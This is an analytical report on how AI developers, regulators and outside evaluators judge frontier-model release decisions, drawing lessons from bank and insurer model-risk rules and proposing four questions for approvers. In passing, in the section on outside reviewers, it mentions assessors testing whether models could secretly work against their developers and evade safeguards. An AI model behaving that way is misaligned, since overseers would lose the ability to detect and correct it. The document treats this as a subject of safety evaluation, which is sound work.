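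The California, New York and Illinois laws are much less specific than the EU's Code about how a developer should reason. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the California and New York laws, along with parts of the AI Act, as requiring developers to "assess and disclose how they identify, evaluate and manage AI-related risks". The summary of the Illinois law in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* mentions a published framework that covers "catastrophic-risk assessment" and a report, before each new or substantially modified model, that includes "summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments". Latham & Watkins describes the Illinois law as borrowing many of its core duties from the other two.

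None of these descriptions mentions assumptions, safety margins or forecasts of later models. A developer may still include them in its framework, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks do address future capabilities. But when summarizing an assessment, a developer can report that a model fell below a threshold without explaining why the test was a good guide to real use.

Illinois also requires an annual audit by an independent third party, which California and New York do not. The audits and the duty to publish a framework both begin on 1 January 2028. Developers must hire auditors "to assess their compliance", according to Wilson Sonsini. The law also sets rules for the auditors' access and for the publication of their results, according to LegiScan's summary.

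A compliance audit would mainly test whether a company did what the law and its own framework require, and might not test whether the company's reasoning was good. For example, an auditor could confirm that Anthropic's February survey took place, and could probably have discovered the missing answer. But an auditor who checked only compliance would have had no reason to raise METR's objection to the answer options.

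What an auditor can check will therefore depend largely on the company's framework. If the framework requires the company to state the assumptions behind every rule-out and to compare old forecasts with outcomes, an auditor can check whether it did both. An auditor can confirm only that senior staff considered the evidence if that is all the framework requires. This gives companies some reason to write vague frameworks, although customers, insurers and courts may prefer specific ones.

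The audits should still be useful, because an auditor with access to internal records could find tests that a company ran and left out of its published summary. Cooley presents the audits as a move away from relying only on what developers report about themselves. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, since the largest developers operate in all three states. That standard may not last, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap*.

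### Federal testing before release

The US government has no public equivalent of the Code. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

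The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore don't know what result would delay a model, how much margin the government requires, or whether it considers later models. California's permits for self-driving cars also depend heavily on what companies report, but companies there know which permit they need and which rules apply.

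Thirty days is also a short time for testing. By the Code's rule of thumb, most evaluations need at least 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days. Government evaluators who received a model 30 days before release would have about two days to discuss the results and no time to repeat a test that went wrong.

A separate agreement between the White House and the companies covers the companies' internal controls. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic met officials on 3 December to set dates for it. They agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also promised to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. The White House's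 announcement did not specify what the auditors should measure or what they should do if they disagreed with a company's conclusions.

### Objections and replies

Critics object first that the Code lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable, a complaint discussed by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The reply is that a developer must set its tiers in advance, so it can't invent a standard after seeing the results. The Code also requires the developer to justify the tiers and the margin to the AI Office.

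That reply is only partly convincing. A developer can revise its framework, as Anthropic did eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. Under the Code, it would have to explain the change and notify the AI Office within five business days, which would expose a convenient revision but not prevent it. In the hypothetical release, the developer could also have set its tier years earlier and still chosen the one margin that let it proceed. The AI Office's willingness to challenge a margin therefore matters more than the tiers.

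There is some sign that the AI Office will be strict. At a meeting in July 2026, it told signatories that they would need exceptional circumstances and strict evidence to rely on the argument that a model adds little to the danger other models already pose, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. If developers could use that argument freely, each could justify its own model by citing the danger from the others.

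A second objection is that the rules produce documents instead of careful thought. In November 2026 a group of civil society organisations and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, complained to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Uuk reports that the group wants the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Barrett and colleagues have a related worry about fluent safety arguments.

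The Code partly addresses this problem. The AI Office can use random samples of a model's work to check whether a score means what the developer claims, and it can ask for many more samples. The developer must keep records of its key decisions, and the Code lists staff feeling free to challenge those decisions as a sign of a healthy company. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, calls the Code a powerful incentive for measurably safer practices. These provisions are worth having, but they depend on someone reading the samples and following up on the records.

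Finally, the rules may demand more than the science can deliver. The Code calls for "state-of-the-art" risk estimates and an appropriate margin, but Anthropic could not justify its own sixfold buffer. The drafters anticipated this problem. They acknowledged that finding the best methods "remains an evolving challenge", allowed estimates in words, and tied the standard to current research so that it rises as methods improve. This flexibility was probably unavoidable in 2025, but it makes forecasts harder to check, because almost any outcome is consistent with a rating of "unlikely", whereas a series of releases can show that a stated probability was badly wrong.

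The drafters recommended reviewing their text regularly, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases and continuous guidance from the AI Office in between. New models are released so quickly that most of the adjustment will have to come through guidance. The drafters also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and warned that "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". The Commission was adding 38 people to the AI Office when enforcement began, according to Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Besides safety forecasts, they have much other work, such as checking that companies label AI-generated images.

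## How reviewers could check that decision-makers understood the assumptions

A developer could fulfil every duty in the EU's Code even if none of its executives understood the argument its evaluators sent to the AI Office. Financial regulators have dealt with this problem for longer. Banks and insurers rely on financial models, which turn data and assumptions into estimates, such as how much a loan portfolio might lose next year. The directors who act on these estimates usually had no part in producing them. According to *Toward Effective Governance of Financial Institutions* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012), boards before the 2008 financial crisis either did not understand how vulnerable their institutions were to a major shock or failed to act prudently.

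### Effective challenge in American banks

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and another banking regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued guidance known as SR 11-7. The letter that introduced it, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), gives two main reasons why a financial model can do harm. The model may contain errors, and even a correct model can lead to a bad decision if people use it wrongly or misunderstand its limitations and assumptions.

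One of the regulators' guiding principles was "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get the model changed. It depends on incentives, competence and influence. At OpenAI in April 2025, the staff who distrusted the GPT-4o update were competent enough to notice that something was wrong but lacked the influence to stop the release.

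SR 11-7 told banks that the people validating a model should generally have no stake in it. Banks also had to compare each model's predictions with what happened and review the model at least once a year. If a bank lacked the data to check a model properly, the regulators expected senior managers to know the model's limitations before using it for a decision. But a manager can read a list of limitations without understanding which ones would change the decision.

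On 17 April 2026 the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge, provided by people with the right expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing in the organisation to bring about change. Two other points apply well to AI evaluations. A bank that extends a model beyond its original purpose should consider analysing the new use further. If a model depends heavily on expert judgement, comparing its results with real outcomes helps show how good that judgement was. Anthropic could do this with its staff survey by checking three months later whether the respondents' predictions had come true.

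The new guidance is weaker in other ways. It drops the annual review, and its governance section doesn't mention directors or senior managers. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, though they may still act if poor management of its models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They also withdrew the OCC's handbook for examiners on model risk management, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The guidance doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents, although KPMG reports that the regulators plan to ask for information about them.

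The record under SR 11-7 was mixed at best. In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase adopted a new model to measure the risk of a large portfolio of credit derivatives. The trading unit's average value at risk (a daily loss that it should only rarely exceed) for the first quarter was $67 million under the new model, compared with $129 million under the old one. The bank's own inquiry later found that a spreadsheet had divided by a sum instead of an average, and that the internal reviewers had hurried under pressure and may have become more willing to overlook flaws. The portfolio lost about $6 billion. JPMorgan had a review process, but its reviewers weren't independent enough to challenge the model effectively.

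Before Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its model showed too much exposure to rising interest rates. In 2022 the bank changed an assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits, which lowered the measured risk but not the real risk. The Federal Reserve's review of the failure called the change poorly supported, and also faulted the Federal Reserve's own supervisors for acting too slowly. A director who knew how much the measured risk depended on that assumption would have had good reason to ask for the evidence behind the change, and might have caught the problem.

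*The loneliness of the model risk manager*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reports that managers at some firms similarly expect models to support decisions they have already made. If the result is inconvenient, they sometimes press the risk team until it looks better. Boards are poor judges of whether this happens to them. *Is Your Board Asking the Really Tough Questions About Risk* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) describes a survey in which about 80% of directors thought their board challenged management effectively when appropriate. EY, which advises banks, observes that most challenge in boardrooms is hard to see and poorly documented, so an outsider would struggle to confirm the directors' opinion.

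### The use test for European insurers

European insurance supervisors test understanding more directly. Under Solvency II, the EU's rules for insurers since 2016, a company must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. It can calculate this amount with a standard formula or, if its supervisor approves, its own internal model. Few insurers have close to 200 years of relevant records, so the result is an extrapolation. The company usually wants a low result because capital is expensive.

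To win approval, the insurer has to pass a "use test" by showing that the model is widely used in running the business and plays an important part in managing risks, making decisions and allocating capital. The supervisors reasoned that managers who depend on a model for their own decisions will notice its faults and press for improvements. People in the company have little reason to care whether a model is right if its only purpose is to produce a figure for the regulator.

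The board is responsible for ensuring that the model remains appropriate. Directors must also be able to demonstrate a general understanding of it, including how it fits the business, its limitations and the risks it leaves out. Senior managers need more detailed knowledge of the parts they use. This division is sensible because a director can know what would make the calculation wrong without being able to repeat it.

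Supervisors check these duties by interviewing directors and managers, reading the minutes of meetings, and looking for evidence that the model's results influenced decisions. Suppose a model estimates that flood insurance in one region needs twice as much capital as managers had thought. The board might raise prices, buy reinsurance, or change nothing because it has reasons to distrust the result. Minutes that record discussion of any of these choices are evidence that directors understood what the result meant. If the minutes record only that the board "noted" the figure, the supervisor has learned very little and should ask the directors about it in person.

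Evaluation results have also changed decisions at AI companies. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after unfavourable results, and Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 after inconclusive ones. These cases don't show whether the people who approved other releases knew which assumptions those approvals depended on.

Outsiders can't easily tell how well the interviews work, because supervisors generally keep what they learn about individual insurers confidential. There is more evidence about use tests from banking, where European rules also require banks to use their internal credit models in their own decisions. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Behn, Haselmann and Vig examined loans made by German banks and found that banks using such models systematically underreported risk, and that those with more to gain underreported it more. A company can therefore use a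 model every day and understand it well, yet still skew its results in its own favour, so reviewers who test understanding also need to check the results.

### What "very low" means to different readers

A supervisor who interviews directors also has to ask what they mean by words such as "unlikely", which can hide large disagreements. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked the colleagues who had agreed to this phrase what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, and until he asked, they had no reason to suspect that they disagreed.

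Psychologists have studied how readers understand the probability terms in reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel defines "very likely" as a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" as one below 10%. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) describes a study in which people were asked what probabilities sentences from the reports conveyed. Their answers tended to be closer to 50% than the panel intended, and varied widely from person to person. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) reports the same pattern across 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared beside the term.

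Where the numbers appear affects how well readers understand probability terms. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested how 924 people interpreted the terms that American intelligence agencies use. Without any guidance, 32% of interpretations on average matched the official meaning. When each sentence included the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", 66% did, so about a third were still wrong. Putting the definitions in a separate table or a mouse-over note brought no substantial improvement.

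In February 2026 Anthropic described the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low", and the EU's Code allows a rating of "unlikely". One executive might take "very low" to mean 1%, and another one in a million, which is 10,000 times lower. The climate panel's scale wouldn't help them much, because its lowest term covers everything below 1%. The experiments suggest that readers usually overestimate small probabilities, which would make executives too cautious. But the participants were not executives who wanted to release a model, and such executives may well read the same words more optimistically.

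If a developer has no good way to choose between 1% and 0.01%, it can give a range and explain why the range is so wide. Figures don't make an estimate more reliable, but they let two people who approve the same release discover that they disagree about it.

### What outside reviewers can see at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic hopes to narrow the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company understands, which assumes that the company understands its own systems.

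The six METR staff have Anthropic's hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague. METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and the company's practices, and Anthropic can't veto publication. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports. These terms are better than those METR had for its autumn assessment. In the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish describes that assessment as separate from the new arrangement.

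Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval before it publishes.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their work:

- Apollo Research will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
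- METR will make two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, that concentrate on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment evaluations that OpenAI runs after training.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will also publish what it finds.

Apollo has published the fullest account of its terms, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares Apollo's terms with METR's terms at Anthropic.

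| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | six people | six people for four months |
| Conversations with staff | allowed as with a colleague, except on restricted subjects | mainly with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Restricted information | customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
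| Redactions | narrow categories set in advance | confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |

Apollo also can't publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Without that access, an assessor might never learn of a warning like the one staff reportedly discussed on Slack before the GPT-4o update.

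OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. However, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledged giving METR a narrower scope than METR had proposed.

None of these published descriptions says that reviewers examine what the people who approve a release understood. The four claims that Apollo will test concern the models' training, their behaviour and whether anyone could detect subversion. OpenAI arranges discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work, who are usually not the people who decide. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports assess what the company wrote, with separate ratings for reasoning and information. For one of these reviews, Anthropic shared a draft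 of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The internal review could show whether someone inside the company had challenged the argument, but METR's questions concerned particular passages in the report, not whether the executives who relied on those passages had understood them.

METR's team at Anthropic is the best placed to check whether decision-makers understood the assumptions, since it can talk to most staff and is allowed to report on the company's practices. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company admits the comparison is imperfect. METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, whereas banks can't refuse examiners, who work for a regulator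 that can order changes.

Reviewers also have few specific claims on which to test an executive. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) observes that AI companies do not make structured, standard claims about risk that outsiders can clearly confirm or refute. An executive who approves "a strong argument that the risk is low" has endorsed a claim too vague to be proven wrong.

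### Four questions before a release

The procedure below is inferred from the practices of banks and insurers and from the cases of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. No AI company is known to use it, and nobody has tested whether it would improve decisions.

Before a release, everyone whose approval it needs answers four questions in writing, without seeing the others' answers:

1. What did the company project from its tests, and how far beyond them?
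2. Which assumption is most likely to fail?
3. What observation would make you reverse your decision?
4. On what date, or after what event, does the claim expire?

Each approver answers written questions about the assumptions. Half a page is enough, but any statement about probability must include a number or a range. The evaluators who ran the tests answer the same questions. A reviewer from neither group then compares the answers and interviews each approver alone, changing one assumption and asking whether the approver would still release the model.

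The interview matters more than the written answers because an assistant or an AI model could draft those. The reviewer should ask what the decision-maker would do if the assumption changed, once by too little to affect the decision and once by enough to reverse it. Someone who would release the model in both cases, or hold it back in both, may not be using the evidence at all, although holding it back appears more careful.

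The third and fourth questions address a problem in several of the earlier cases. OpenAI promised to keep monitoring models after tests and live trials disagreed, but did not say publicly what result would lead it to withdraw one. Anthropic's claim about Claude Opus 4.6 had no expiry date, though it was losing its value within weeks.

### An imaginary release

An online pharmacy wants to release an assistant that answers customers' questions about their medicines. It worries most that the assistant will fail to warn a customer about a dangerous combination of drugs. It has decided in advance to release the assistant only if it can show, with 95% confidence, that this happens in fewer than 10 of every 100,000 conversations. It expects 20 million conversations in the first three months.

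The evaluators test 60,000 conversations, and an automated grader finds no failures. If the grader caught everything, the upper bound would be 3/60,000, or 5 in 100,000. But when pharmacists planted errors in some test conversations, the grader caught only 80% of them. If *n* is the number of test conversations and *d* is the share of errors that the grader catches, then

upper bound = 3/(*n* × *d*) = 3/(60,000 × 0.8) = 6.25 in 100,000

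This is below the limit of 10, so the assistant passes. In the first three months there could still be up to 1,250 failures.

The release needs the approval of the head of safety and the head of product. Their written answers differ considerably.

| Question | Evaluators | Head of safety | Head of product |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was projected? | from 60,000 conversations to 20 million, with up to 1,250 failures | from 60,000 conversations to 20 million, with up to 1,000 failures | "extensive testing found no failures" |
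| Weakest assumption | the grader catches 80% of errors | customers will ask about the same medicines as in the tests | "none of concern" |
| What would reverse the decision? | 5 confirmed failures in 50,000 real conversations | 5 confirmed failures in 50,000 real conversations | "a clear rise in complaints" |
| Expiry | three months, or any change of model | any change of model | the next annual review |

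The head of safety has left out the correction for the grader, a small error that doesn't affect the decision. She has also chosen a different assumption than the evaluators did. The reviewer shouldn't count that choice as a mistake, because the head of safety may know something the evaluators don't, such as a plan to sell a new group of medicines. If there is such a plan, the evaluators should test conversations about those medicines before the release.

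The head of product's answers are more worrying. Complaints are a poor warning because a customer who never hears about a dangerous combination doesn't know to complain. An annual review would also come long after the pharmacy had replaced the model.

The reviewer now asks each of them to suppose that the grader catches 70% of errors. The upper bound rises to about 7.1 in 100,000, still below the limit, and both would go ahead. Then the reviewer lowers the figure to 40%, which gives 12.5 in 100,000. The head of safety would now delay the release. She asks how many more tests would bring the bound back to the limit, and the evaluators work it out:

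*n* = 3/(0.0001 × 0.4) = 75,000

Another 15,000 conversations without a detected failure would therefore be enough. The head of product would still go ahead "because the tests were clean", so he has taken the absence of detected failures as proof that no failures occurred.

The pharmacy doesn't have to cancel the release, since the real grader catches 80% of errors and the assistant meets the limit. But the head of product shouldn't approve it yet. The evaluators explain the problem to him, and the reviewer repeats the interview with a different assumption, such as the share of test conversations that are near-copies of one another. The reviewer records both attempts. If the head of product fails again, the company could give the decision to someone else or, if several people have made the same mistake, ask the evaluators to write a clearer explanation.

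After three months, the pharmacy compares the number of confirmed failures with the forecast. Over several releases, it can also check whether the approvers who did well in interviews made better decisions. If they didn't, the interviews are not worth the time.

### Rehearsal, cost and independence

Staff would soon learn the four questions and coach executives to answer them well. Some rehearsal would be useful, because an executive who has practised explaining which assumptions matter has probably learned something about them. Memorised answers help less in the interview, where the reviewer chooses the assumption and its new value. But a well-coached executive could still pass by learning the company's limit and comparing each new figure with it. The procedure is much better at detecting complete misunderstanding than at distinguishing good judgement from good preparation.

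The check would not take much time. If four approvers each spend an hour and a reviewer spends two days on each release, a company that releases a model every two months would use 24 hours of executives' time and 12 days of a reviewer's time a year. The delay might matter more, especially in a week when a competitor releases something. Approvers can write their answers while the final tests are running, and a company could skip the interview for a minor update. However, OpenAI considered the April 2025 update to GPT-4o too subtle to announce, so the evaluators should help decide which updates are minor.

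A more serious difficulty is that outside reviewers have limited time. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a leading AI company and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He may be right, but interviewing a few approvers would take far less time than reading every test record, and reviewers could use the answers to decide which records to read first.

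Confidentiality is less of an obstacle to this check than it was to METR's autumn assessment. Without revealing how the model works, a reviewer could report that three of four approvers identified the evaluators' main assumption and that one would have released the model under any assumption. A reviewer can also vouch for what readers don't see, as METR did in 2025 when it read the full version of an Anthropic risk report and found the company's redactions justified on balance. Apollo's terms would be a bigger problem, because Apollo could publish what it learned from interviewing an employee only if OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo found other evidence for it.

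Company lawyers would probably object to the second question. If a release caused harm, a signed statement of the assumption most likely to fail could become evidence in a lawsuit. Executives might protect themselves by answering vaguely or listing many assumptions. Regulators could reduce this problem by protecting honest answers, as some countries do for pilots who report their own mistakes. Legislators might not want to give AI companies that protection while courts are hearing lawsuits over deaths.

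The reviewer's independence is harder to secure. Reuters reports that experts are concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, but it still needs their permission to continue its work. Some critics compare private AI auditors to accounting firms with conflicts of interest and want governments to do the auditing. A reviewer who tells a chief executive that he has misunderstood his company's evidence risks losing access, and this puts more pressure on the reviewer than criticising a model does.

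The EU's AI Office could ask the four questions when it requests information about a model. From 2028, Illinois's auditors could check the answers if a company's framework required them. Both would depend less on the company's goodwill than METR does. Until then, a company could have its board appoint the reviewer for a fixed term and promise to publish the reasons for any early dismissal.

An executive may also understand the assumptions and release a dangerous model anyway, because the company needs the revenue or a competitor is ahead. The German banks' models were most biased where the banks had most to gain, and better understanding would not have removed that bias. The written answers would at least show what the executive knew and what result was supposed to change the decision. If that result appeared and the company kept using the model, it could not blame a misunderstanding.
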